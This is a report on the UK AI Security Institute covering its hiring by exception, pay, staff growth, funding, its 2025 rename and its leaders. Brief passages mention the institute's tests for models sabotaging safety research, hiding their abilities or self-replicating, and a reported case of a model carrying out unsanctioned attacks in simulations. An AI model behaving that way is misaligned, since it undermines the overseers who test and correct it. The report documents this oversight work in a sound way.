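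The Treasury's rules on high salaries also apply to the institute, and HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) sets out the current process. Any approval the Treasury gave for the institute's pay scale does not appear to be public, so Parliament and the public can see what the institute pays but not why the Treasury accepted it.

### Permission to hire without open competition

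High pay made the hiring rules harder to satisfy. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a department needs the Commission's approval before appointing someone by exception if either the grade or the salary reaches Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the band for directors. If both are below that band, the department can make the appointment itself, in most cases for no more than two years.

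In April 2024 Pay Band 2, the pay band for directors, started at £98,000. The institute's Level 4 ends below that, at £95,000, and its Level 5 starts above it, at £105,000. DSIT could therefore appoint a Level 4 engineer by exception without asking anyone outside the department, but it had to apply to the Commission for a Level 5 engineer, even one who would manage nobody.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify this, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative, such as a scheme for people with criminal convictions. The institute's case fell under the first ground. The Commission sorts exceptions into ten categories, including temporary appointments (Exception 1), secondments (Exception 3) and people with highly specialist skills (Exception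 4).

The institute was already using exceptions when it asked for more freedom. DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), an advert from that August for a designer of software interfaces, offered a 12 to 24 month contract described as "Temporary (not fair and open)". Advertising a post publicly does not by itself satisfy the law, which also requires the department to run the whole selection under the Commission's principles. The exception let the institute depart from that procedure, though in this case at least it still looked for candidates in public. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that month said that 16 exceptions in July and August were typical for the department, and that many of its recent ones were for technical staff at the institute.

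The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, published on 21 January 2026, gives the fullest account of this hiring. In 2024 the institute approached the Commission because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after specialists in the world, who expected to start work about a week after applying.

The Commission gave no source for the one-week figure, which is hard to accept as a general rule because most people with a job have to give more than a week's notice before starting another. The figure may describe the time from application to offer at the fastest companies. The institute had a case for faster hiring even without matching that figure, because a candidate with an offer from a lab may well accept it while a department is still writing the job description.

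In its formal case, DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that the jobs needed technical skills not available elsewhere in government. To reduce the risk of poor or unfair appointments, the institute proposed several rounds of interviews covering technical ability and behaviour.

The Commission agreed to try a class approval, which is permission for a limited number of exceptional appointments of a defined kind. Suppose the institute finds an engineer it wants to hire for £115,000. Without a class approval, it must write a business case for her, send it to the Commission and wait for an answer. With one, the Commission has already agreed to, say, ten such appointments before anyone knows who will fill them. The institute interviews the engineer, makes her an offer and reports the appointment afterwards. (The number ten is only for illustration;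 the Commission did not publish the size of the allowance.)

The permission came with conditions, which the Commission called "guardrails", on the type of job and how the institute assessed candidates. It first covered a small number of people. The Commission checked whether the institute was keeping to the conditions, and the institute reported back regularly and improved its procedures. The Commission then enlarged the pilot and let DSIT make more exceptions, which it called "earned autonomy". It also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders can see who has received the better-paid posts.

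The Commission later offered class approvals to other organisations, though it did not name them in its account. It issued ten class approvals in the year to March 2025, according to its annual report (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians on secondments of up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another allowed the Central Digital and Data Office to borrow digital specialists from outside government. If the idea did start with the institute, it spread within months, and the institute gave Whitehall both AI expertise and a faster way for other departments to bring in outsiders.

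### Fifteen appointments in seven months

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) shows how much the institute used its permission. It covers appointments reported between April and September 2025 and a few from October. It also includes bulk approvals, which let a department appoint a group of people it has already named.

| Programme | Appointments | Type | Length |
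|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority, lawyers | 12 | Secondment | 5–8 months |
| Foreign Office, senior research fellows | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Department for Education, school improvement adviser | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| DSIT, digital secondments | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

The institute made 15 of the 33 appointments, more than any other organisation, and was the only one to recruit people directly. All the others borrowed staff from other employers, to which the staff would presumably return. The other departments therefore used the same procedure for a different purpose, at least among better-paid staff in those months.

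The institute used exceptions mostly to hire researchers and engineers, including its head of alignment and several software engineers. It also used them to build the organisation around its researchers, hiring a head of testing, a technical engagement lead, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer.

Fifteen is a minimum. The Commission left out anyone whose name it had withheld for confidentiality, which may matter at an institute that works with the intelligence agencies. Engineers at Levels 3 and 4 would not normally appear either, because they earn less than the threshold. The list also does not cover people the Commission approved individually or those hired through open competition, so it cannot show what share of the institute's staff joined by exception. For scale, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reports 176 requests at or above Pay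 Band 2 from the whole civil service between January and November 2025.

### Did standards hold?

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said the Commission had helped with the institute's scheme "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. Jade Leung said the scheme let the institute compete for people in demand around the world. They had designed the scheme together, so both had reason to be pleased with it, and neither gave figures for how many people applied, how long hiring took or how well the recruits performed.

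The claim is plausible for technical ability. A coding test followed by an interview with working researchers probably identifies a good engineer better than a panel that scores polished stories about past behaviour. The institute also had little reason to accept weak candidates, since companies would soon notice if its testers did not understand the models.

The effect on fairness is harder to judge. Open competition protects people who have the skills but don't know anyone on the team, and a demanding interview doesn't help candidates who are never invited to one. Critics complained in 2023 that the Taskforce recruited from a narrow circle. A faster procedure with fewer formal steps could make that problem worse, because managers in a hurry tend to start with people they know. Public adverts reduce the risk. The institute also collects expressions of interest from people who don't see a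 suitable vacancy, and its recruiters contact them if one comes up. This gives people without contacts at the institute a way to be considered, but it also lets managers choose whom to approach before any vacancy is public.

In November 2024 the Commission advised departments to keep exceptional appointments short and to fill the posts through full competition as soon as possible. It criticised some departments for requesting the maximum of two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. Yet all 15 of the institute's published appointments, which the Commission later allowed, were for two years. The Commission must have accepted the reasons in this case, but it has not published them.

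It is also odd that the institute's 15 appointments all came under Exception 1, for temporary staff, rather than Exception 4, for highly specialist skills, since the case for the scheme rested partly on rare skills. The Commission had explained in its review that Exception 1 requires only an urgent or short-term need, not unusual expertise. The need for AI testing was certainly urgent, but by 2025 it was hardly short-term, since the government had made the institute a permanent body in November 2023.

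The class approval probably reduced scrutiny only slightly. In the year to March 2025 the Commission considered 461 requests for exceptions of all kinds. It approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refused eight. At that rate, it would almost certainly have approved most of the institute's recruits individually, so the class approval mainly saved time. It may still have removed a useful check, because managers who have to justify each appointment in writing might think harder about whether a competition is possible.

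The Commission rated DSIT's recruitment "fair", the second of four ratings, in 2024–25. That rating reveals little about the institute's own hiring, because a full audit covered only six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions from each department and may have included none of the institute's appointments.

After the first rush, the institute seems to have moved at least partly towards ordinary competition. Its April 2026 recruitment of research scientists at Levels 4 to 6 looks like a normal civil service competition, apart from the pay. The institute listed every selection criterion in the advert, as the Commission requires, and promised to keep good candidates on a reserve list for a year.

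### What an applicant has to go through

Candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Policy and operations candidates do not take coding tests but may have to give a presentation or complete a take-home task. Their interviews follow civil service rules, but the institute does not require them to use the STAR formula.

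By November 2026 the institute was telling applicants that it might use AI tools to summarise their applications and help rank them against the published criteria. It said that people made every decision and that the tools did not look elsewhere for information about candidates.

Every successful candidate has to pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the basic check for people who work with government information. In its adverts, the institute also states a "strong preference" for people who could pass the Counter Terrorism Check. Because of the usual two-year residence rule, a researcher who has just arrived from abroad may be at a disadvantage even when the post is open to her. The institute could in principle give her work that needs no clearance until she qualifies, but a two-year contract would be nearly over by then.

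The institute is usually open to foreign technical staff, but in its April 2026 campaign for research scientists, DSIT would not sponsor visas. The post was broadly open only to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens who already had the right to work in Britain, and certain Europeans and Turkish nationals. An American in Berkeley with no other passport could not normally have applied. This more conventional procedure excluded some of the people most likely to add to London's supply of safety researchers. Hiring by exception may admit more foreigners, though it may also be less open to people in Britain whom the institute does not already know.

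The fixed term is the other major drawback for an outsider. A civil servant on loan can agree in advance what grade she will return to, and a secondee still has an employer, but someone who resigns from a company or emigrates to take a two-year post has neither. The institute asked candidates for research director to commit to at least 12 months, so it evidently did not expect everyone to stay for long. Two years may be enough for a young researcher who wants experience before moving on, but the choice is harder for someone with a family, particularly if her right to live in Britain depends on the job.

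To stay on after her contract ends, she can apply for another post in open competition, or DSIT can ask the Commission to extend her appointment. Across the civil service in 2024–25, the Commission considered 49 requests to extend exceptional appointments at or above Pay Band 2, and refused two. A department can also make a temporary appointee permanent if the Commission approves a fair way of assessing her on merit. The Commission considered 39 such cases in the same year. The first of the institute's 15 published appointments should complete their two years around spring 2027.

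## Growth in staff and money, 2024 to 2026

The 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list joined a fast-growing organisation. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and a technical team of 100 by August 2025. Its funding also rose, but some of the published sums overlap, so adding them together can count the same money twice.

### The number of staff

| Date | Technical staff | All staff |
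|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure |
| August 2025 | 100 | no figure |
| May 2026 | no figure | roughly 100 (press report) |
| June 2026 | over 100 | no figure |
| November 2026 | over 100 | no figure |

All but one of these figures come from the institute itself. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute mentioned its "100-person technical team" in an advert for a research director. In June 2026, it listed "100+ technical staff" on its *About* page, separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. In November 2026, it still claimed over 100 technical staff on its home page and said it was "scaling quickly".

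If these figures are right, the whole organisation must have well over 100 people. Yet a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026 gave it roughly 100 employees in all. The newspaper most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total. Computer Weekly seems to have made the same mistake two years earlier. Its article *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* gave the institute "just over 30 London staff", but Hogarth's figure of over 30 covered only technical researchers. The institute may include secondees, part-time staff and contractors in its own count, which would make the gap between its figures and the New York Times total smaller than it looks.

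In February 2024, Saqib Bhatti, then a junior minister, told MPs that the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together had roughly 200 officials, including people working on regulation, strategy and international relations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He did not say how many of them belonged to the institute.

The institute is also slow to update its website. In early 2026 one of its pages still gave the figure "over 30 technical staff", which was nearly two years old by then. The "over 100" figure may be out of date too. The technical team could have reached 130 by November 2026 or hardly grown since August 2025.

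If technical staff stayed for two years on average, a team of 100 would lose 50 people a year and need to hire about one a week to stay the same size.

Hogarth's target was 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The institute had passed it by August 2025 but may have missed the deadline. If the team grew at a steady rate between May 2024 and August 2025, it gained between four and five people a month and had just over 60 at the end of 2024. If it kept to the two a month of early 2024 until the end of the year, it had about 45 by then and needed seven a month to reach 100 by August. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* how many models the institute had tested, but not how many people it employed. That might mean that recruitment was behind, or they may have thought the tests more interesting.

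The extra staff don't seem to have increased the number of models tested each year by much. Ilott and Leung counted 16 in the first year. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the total had reached more than 30 by December 2025. That suggests about 15 in the second year, though the figure could be higher. The larger team instead took on more kinds of work. In 2025 it built a test for early signs of self-replication, looked for ways to catch models hiding their abilities, and published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Testing a model also takes longer when there are more dangers to test for.

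### What the government has promised to spend

| Announced or reported | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | not stated |
| 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| May 2026 (press report) | £360 million | not stated |
| June 2026 | £66 million | each financial year |
| October 2026 | £120 million | not stated |

Only the sums from April 2023, the Spending Review and October 2026 are separate announcements, and they total £460 million. Adding up the whole table gives £886 million because it counts some money more than once. Even £460 million may be too high for the institute alone, because the first £100 million was originally also meant for infrastructure and public service procurement.

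The £240 million was part of a £2 billion package for the government's AI action plan, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The package covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. If the institute's share is spread evenly over those years, it gets £60 million a year, close to the £66 million it gives as its annual funding. The £240 million and the annual budget are therefore probably much the same money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, cited both figures as evidence that the institute was the best-funded body of its kind, and readers could easily take them for separate sums.

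The New York Times gave no breakdown of its £360 million. It may have rounded £364 million, the sum of the first £100 million and four years at £66 million. In that case the figure mixes money the institute had already spent with money it was still due to receive, and should not be added to either. The £240 million and the £120 million also add up to £360 million, but the newspaper published its figure five months before the government announced the £120 million.

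The latest funding increase followed months in which OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government announced the new spending two days later, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The additional £120 million was for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). John Healey, the Chancellor, confirmed the sum in his Budget, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) summarised.

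The effect of the £120 million on the institute's annual budget depends on how many years it covers. The Treasury said that extra funding for the AI Economics Institute, a separate body, would cover three years, but it gave no period for the AI Security Institute. If the £120 million covers the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget from about £60 million to £100 million. If it covers a single year, it triples that year's budget.

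Most of the other money announced that month will go elsewhere. The trade association techUK, which had asked for more funding for the institute, put the total for AI security at over £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026), and the institute's £120 million is less than a third of this. The rest includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, but that money pays for national supercomputers that other researchers use too.

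### Is it one of the largest safety employers?

In May 2024 Hogarth called the institute's team one of the largest "safety evaluation teams globally". By August 2025 the institute described itself as the largest team in any government working to understand AI's capabilities and risks. That December the UK government (2025) claimed that the institute had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. The two later claims compare the institute only with other government teams and exclude those at AI companies.

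The claim about governments is probably true. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the New York Times. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. If the American centre spent its entire budget on salaries, it could employ about 50 people at the British institute's top rate of £145,000, or about 70 at the £105,000 that a Level 5 engineer earns. It could match a technical team of 100 only by paying much less or borrowing staff from other agencies. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. China's is the hardest to rule out as having a larger team, since China could easily afford one and might not publish its size.

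Comparing the institute with AI companies is harder, because there is no agreed definition of a safety researcher. The New York Times described the institute's staff as a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers". These people are essential for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but few would call themselves alignment researchers. The technical staff also include software engineers who build tools for their colleagues. Only three of the eight openings the institute listed in October 2026 clearly concerned alignment or the control of AI agents. Vacancies are a rough guide to the existing team, but they suggest that a strict count of safety researchers would leave out much of it.

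The same problem arises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A narrow count of their safety staff would include only alignment and control researchers. A broad one would add the engineers who build filters against misuse, the teams who test models before release and perhaps the people who investigate abusive accounts. Comparing all of the institute's technical staff with only the companies' alignment researchers will probably put the institute at or near the top. It will look quite small if the comparison is between its alignment and control researchers and everyone who works on safety at one of the companies.

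Comparisons between employers are more useful when they apply the same definition to all of them. On a broad count, the institute is probably one of the largest safety employers in the world, though the biggest companies may well be larger. Its position is much less certain on a narrow count, and Google DeepMind alone may employ more alignment researchers. Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research do work more like the institute's, since they also test other people's models, and a technical team of 100 would be very large for such an organisation.

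In 2023, Google DeepMind was London's largest employer of AI safety researchers, and the government employed one safety researcher. The city now has two large employers, DeepMind and the Institute, so people who want to do safety work there without joining a company that builds frontier models have far more jobs to choose from.

### The San Francisco office

The San Francisco office that Hogarth announced in May 2024 was due to open that summer with an initial team of technical staff and a research director. The government wanted to recruit there and to work more closely with the American institute and with AI companies in the area. Computer Weekly noted that the government had not specified the roles or how many people it would hire. The AI Safety Institute said it would advertise jobs there "soon".

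The California office seems to have disappeared from the institute's plans. Ilott and Leung did not mention it when they reviewed the first year that November, and neither did Beaumont in his review of 2025. Both reviews discussed cooperation with other countries, so a working office would have been an obvious thing to include. In August 2025 the institute was looking for a research director, who had to spend at least three days a week in London. In November 2026 its *Careers* page offered a choice of offices in London and six other British towns and cities, including Darlington and Salford, but none abroad.

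There is little sign that the institute's San Francisco office became a place to recruit, which was one of the main reasons for having it. A few staff could have been based there without the institute advertising it. The government changed in July 2024, and the new ministers may have had other priorities. The institute does not appear to have explained what happened.

The institute has no office in California, so it has to persuade Americans to move. Some do, including Xander Davies, a 25-year-old who studied at Harvard. He leads the institute's red team, which tries to get past models' safeguards, and told the New York Times that he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. But people with families or high salaries in the Bay Area are much less likely to move, and the senior researchers the institute particularly needs are more likely to have both.

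### Who the institute wanted in late 2026

The institute's job board listed eight openings on 12 October 2026, all in London. Four were expressions of interest, for the core technology team, cyber and autonomous systems, controls and forensics for AI agents, and the post of research director. The other four were for specific jobs:

- an engineering lead for research on how AI influences people
- a senior software engineer for work on chemical and biological risks
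- a workstream lead to study the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them
- a research engineer or scientist for the alignment red team

Six weeks later, the careers page showed a message that there were no open technical roles. The institute was probably still hiring. The page loads its vacancies by script, so the message may appear when the list fails to load, and an advert for a workplace technology engineer appeared directly below it. The institute was also still accepting expressions of interest for its cyber and autonomous systems team that month.

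Lack of money probably isn't limiting the size of the team. Even if all 100 technical staff were at Level 7, the top of the normal pay scale, their salaries and pensions would cost £16.7 million a year before employer's taxes, about a quarter of a £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contracts and grants to outside researchers. But doubling the technical team at that level would add only another £16.7 million a year, while the additional £120 million from the government would provide £40 million a year if spread over three years.

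More funding would let the institute hire more people at its normal maximum pay of £145,000 but would not by itself raise that maximum. The New York Times called recruitment a challenge and reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

The vacancies also suggest that senior people are the scarcest. Two of the four specific jobs were for leads and a third was for a senior engineer. The institute advertised for a research director in August 2025 and was inviting interest in the same kind of post 14 months later. It may have appointed someone in between, since the original advert allowed for new teams as well as existing ones. But it wanted a record of leading successful research teams and, typically, more than five years of modern machine learning research. Few people have both, and AI companies are also trying to hire them.

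The institute was also losing some of its leaders. By November 2026 it listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, and Jade Leung had become vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A shortage of leaders makes it harder to use junior recruits well. The research director's duties in the 2025 advert included developing the institute's "strongest mid-level and junior researchers", and a team that doubles its junior staff without adding people to guide them may produce more tests without improving their quality.

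Another possible explanation for the short list of jobs is that the institute was waiting for permission or funding to create more posts. Half of the openings were expressions of interest, and the list dates from 12 days before the government announced the extra £120 million. A longer list in 2027 would support this explanation. If the institute then advertises many junior posts and fills them quickly but is still looking for research directors, the shortage of senior candidates will be much clearer.

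The Budget may also make those candidates harder to find. It included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The unit will need people who understand how such agents behave and can trace what they have done. The institute was already looking for people with those skills in October.

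## The change from Safety to Security in 2025

In October 2026 the institute was advertising for people to work on alignment and on how AI influences people. When Peter Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, some commentators thought it was giving up much of this kind of research. The institute's range of research affects recruitment, because alignment researchers and social scientists are unlikely to join an institute that has no work for them.

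### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government said the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly to find ways of stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre.

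Kyle also gave an economic reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, arguing that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. After mentioning the recent success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, he told staff to take a leading role in testing models from any country. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

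The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said of the staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that DSIT dealt with these issues elsewhere. Kyle (2025) cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test unreleased models for bias. The institute was one of the few organisations outside the AI companies that could have done so.

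The institute's remit still included loss of control. In Munich, Kyle said that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But the government left this out of its press release, and every example in the release involved a criminal or an attacker. An alignment researcher who read only the release could reasonably have concluded that the institute was no longer interested in alignment.

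### Research before and after

The AI Security Institute's blog is the best public guide to what its teams were doing, because many posts are labelled with a team's name. The table compares the year before the change with the 20 months after it.

| Subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | February 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | no posts | outside the remit |
| AI's influence on people | one post | four posts |
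| Crime | no separate team | new team; posts on fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Alignment | no posts directly on the subject | tests of several models; funding for outside research |
| Control | no posts | four posts from the control team |
| Safety cases | three posts | one example, from the red team |
| Cyber, chemical and biological risks | regular testing | regular testing |

Bias was the only subject that Kyle removed, and the institute had published very little on it. The institute's first technical results, released in May 2024, nine months before the change, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, AI agents and safeguards. The founding paper had listed bias in 2023, so the institute had probably moved away from it well before the Munich announcement.

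The institute's research on AI's influence on people grew after the change. It had previously studied whether people want AI to be more human-like. Afterwards it examined whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and *Science* published its large study of persuasion. In 2026 it tested how a question's wording affects a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study that is hard to describe as security research, working with the government's Future of Work Unit to measure how much AI raises productivity in common work tasks.

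The AI Security Institute also had senior jobs in this area. In June 2026 Chris Summerfield was still a research director there, and the institute listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. According to AIDAQ's 2026 speaker biography, *Konstantin Sietzy*, Sietzy was the deputy director in charge of a research unit that tested frontier models and worked on reducing their effects on society. That description could cover fraud and other crimes as well as the subjects Summerfield had come to study.

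Alignment and control also became more prominent. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Munich, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. That November it described testing three of Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment, including one before its release. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. By then it was also funding research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which had 60 projects in its first group.

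Work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, is harder to trace. The institute had begun this work with loss of control in mind, and the last post under the safety-case label appeared four days before Kyle's speech. The red team published an example safety case in May 2025, so the institute had not abandoned the method. It may have moved the people working on it to other teams.

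All of this evidence comes from publications, which are a rough guide to how many people worked on each subject. The blog is least reliable on national security because the institute cannot publish its most sensitive results, so that work may have grown much more than the posts suggest.

### Whether the remit became narrower

Two technology news sites read the announcement as a retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* also described security as the narrower term, since safety covered AI's effects on society and misinformation from chatbots.

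Critics of the change were right about bias, and people who worked on discrimination lost a possible employer in government. But Computing overstated how much the institute had been doing on bias and free speech, and the institute's later study of chatbots and voters dealt with the problem that TechRadar expected it to leave out. The institute went on studying how AI affects society, but not whether models treat some groups worse than others.

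*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, accepted that the change might be only in name, but saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" to harm with a clear perpetrator. It was concerned about AI that malfunctions in a power grid or a financial market without anyone attacking it. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aircraft while ignoring whether the aircraft is safe.

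This was a fair criticism of the press release, but Kyle answered part of it in his speech the same day, and the institute answered more of it in later research. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is about loss of control, which can happen without a human attacker. The Straits Times quoted its warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute has published less on the ordinary failures that the Center for AI Policy also had in mind, such as unreliable AI in a water company.

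### The government's claim that little had changed

Ministers presented the new name as a better description of the same work. In a written statement to Parliament titled "AI Security Institute", Kyle said the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth also said that the focus had been on security from the start.

This is mostly true of the research, but "always" is too strong. When MPs asked about the institute's narrow interests in November 2023, Matt Clifford defended it by pointing to its presentation on bias at the Bletchley summit. Fifteen months later, the government told Parliament that the staff's work did not centre on bias. Both statements may be literally correct, but ministers and their advisers stressed bias when critics accused them of ignoring it and played it down when that suited them better.

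The change may also have protected the institute. Labour had inherited it from Rishi Sunak's government, and Kyle had little to gain from defending a body that opponents could portray as policing speech. The Center for AI Policy said some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a "highly partisan issue". Kyle's insistence that his scientists did not judge bias looks like a response to that suspicion, though he did not give it as a reason for the change. The new name may have helped the institute secure generous Treasury funding later that year, but the Treasury might have given an AI Safety Institute the same amount.

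The language of safety soon returned. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, without mentioning crime or national security. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on "AI safety" and said the institute would publish details of new standards for other governments to discuss.

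### Closer ties with defence and intelligence

Heidy Khlaaf, who had been due to lead a joint cybersecurity project with the Taskforce in 2023, considered the new partnerships more important than the new name. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she argued that the work with the defence laboratory showed the government moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating the dangers of such use, but feared that superficial checks would make unsafe systems look ready. She also wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

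Kyle had described the laboratory's task more narrowly, as helping to assess what frontier AI could do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses. Such assessments test for danger, and they don't show that the institute was helping the armed forces adopt AI. Khlaaf's point about industry is stronger. The institute later deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind and began one with Microsoft, and it still depended on companies for access to models. But it has published findings unfavourable to those companies. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

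The institute has also been more open than Kyle suggested in Munich, where he said the government would share the results of the wider testing with allies but could not discuss them publicly. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The appointment of Adam Beaumont as interim director in autumn 2025 seemed to confirm a turn towards the intelligence agencies, as he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. He had also run an AI research laboratory and led responses to major terrorist incidents, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. He succeeded the founding director, Ollie Ilott, who became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August and remained responsible for the institute in that post, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*.

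The institute confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment appeared to "cement" the focus on national security and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

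Events since then support Transformer better than Hersey. The institute was already close to the intelligence agencies, since the head of GCHQ had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, and appointing a director from GCHQ is unlikely to have weakened that connection. But under Beaumont the institute published its persuasion study and several alignment tests, and announced the first awards from the Alignment Project. He may not have started this work, but he evidently let it continue. He returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026, after less than a year as director.

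### Who runs the institute now

In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete had succeeded Beaumont as director and that Nate Burnikell was the chief strategy officer. De Zoete was a technology entrepreneur and government adviser and did not come from an intelligence agency. By 30 November the institute was calling both men its directors.

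De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and worked for the campaign to leave the European Union. Burnikell is a career civil servant who was head of safety at the 2023 Taskforce and later ran the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

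Hogarth was still the chair in July 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has replaced him. The institute's leaders in late 2026 were therefore largely people who had helped to create it under its old name. But neither director made his career as an AI researcher. Leung, now vice-chair, no longer worked there full-time, and Irving was no longer chief scientist, so the institute had fewer senior technical people at the top to attract recruits.

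### Whether the name changed who applied or left

There is no public evidence that the change of name discouraged researchers from joining the institute or led any to leave. The institute has not published application figures or reasons for leaving, and no departing researcher seems to have blamed the new name. The technical team continued to grow in 2025, so the change did not stop recruitment. But a larger budget and growing public interest in AI could have hidden a modest loss of applicants.

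The institute also barely changed how it presented itself to candidates. In December 2025 it was still telling them that it had started at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit because the government needed technical expertise. In October 2026 its home page still referred to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

The departures that followed the name change have other explanations or no public explanation. The Cabinet Office attributed Leung's decision to step back to personal circumstances. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, left in the autumn of 2026 to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. The charity's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* does not link her move to the name change, and she had probably joined the institute before it. Hogarth was talking about Burnham's decision to break up DSIT, not the name change, when he warned in 2026 that civil servants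 leave when governments reorganise at random, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

The limits on the remit probably mattered more to applicants than the name change did. After February 2025, specialists in algorithmic discrimination had little reason to apply, while experts on online fraud had a new reason to. Some safety researchers may also have decided not to apply because they did not want to work alongside defence and intelligence agencies, but they would not appear in the institute's staff lists or among the people who left.

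## Research grants to people outside the institute

Many researchers would not join the institute, because they have a permanent university post, live abroad or don't want to be civil servants. The institute can still pay them to work on AI safety. Between October 2024 and July 2025 it opened three grant programmes, the first for people in Britain and the other two for people in any country.

| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
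|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total funding | up to £8.5 million | £5 million | over £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of award | up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
| Applications | over 300 | no figure | over 800 |
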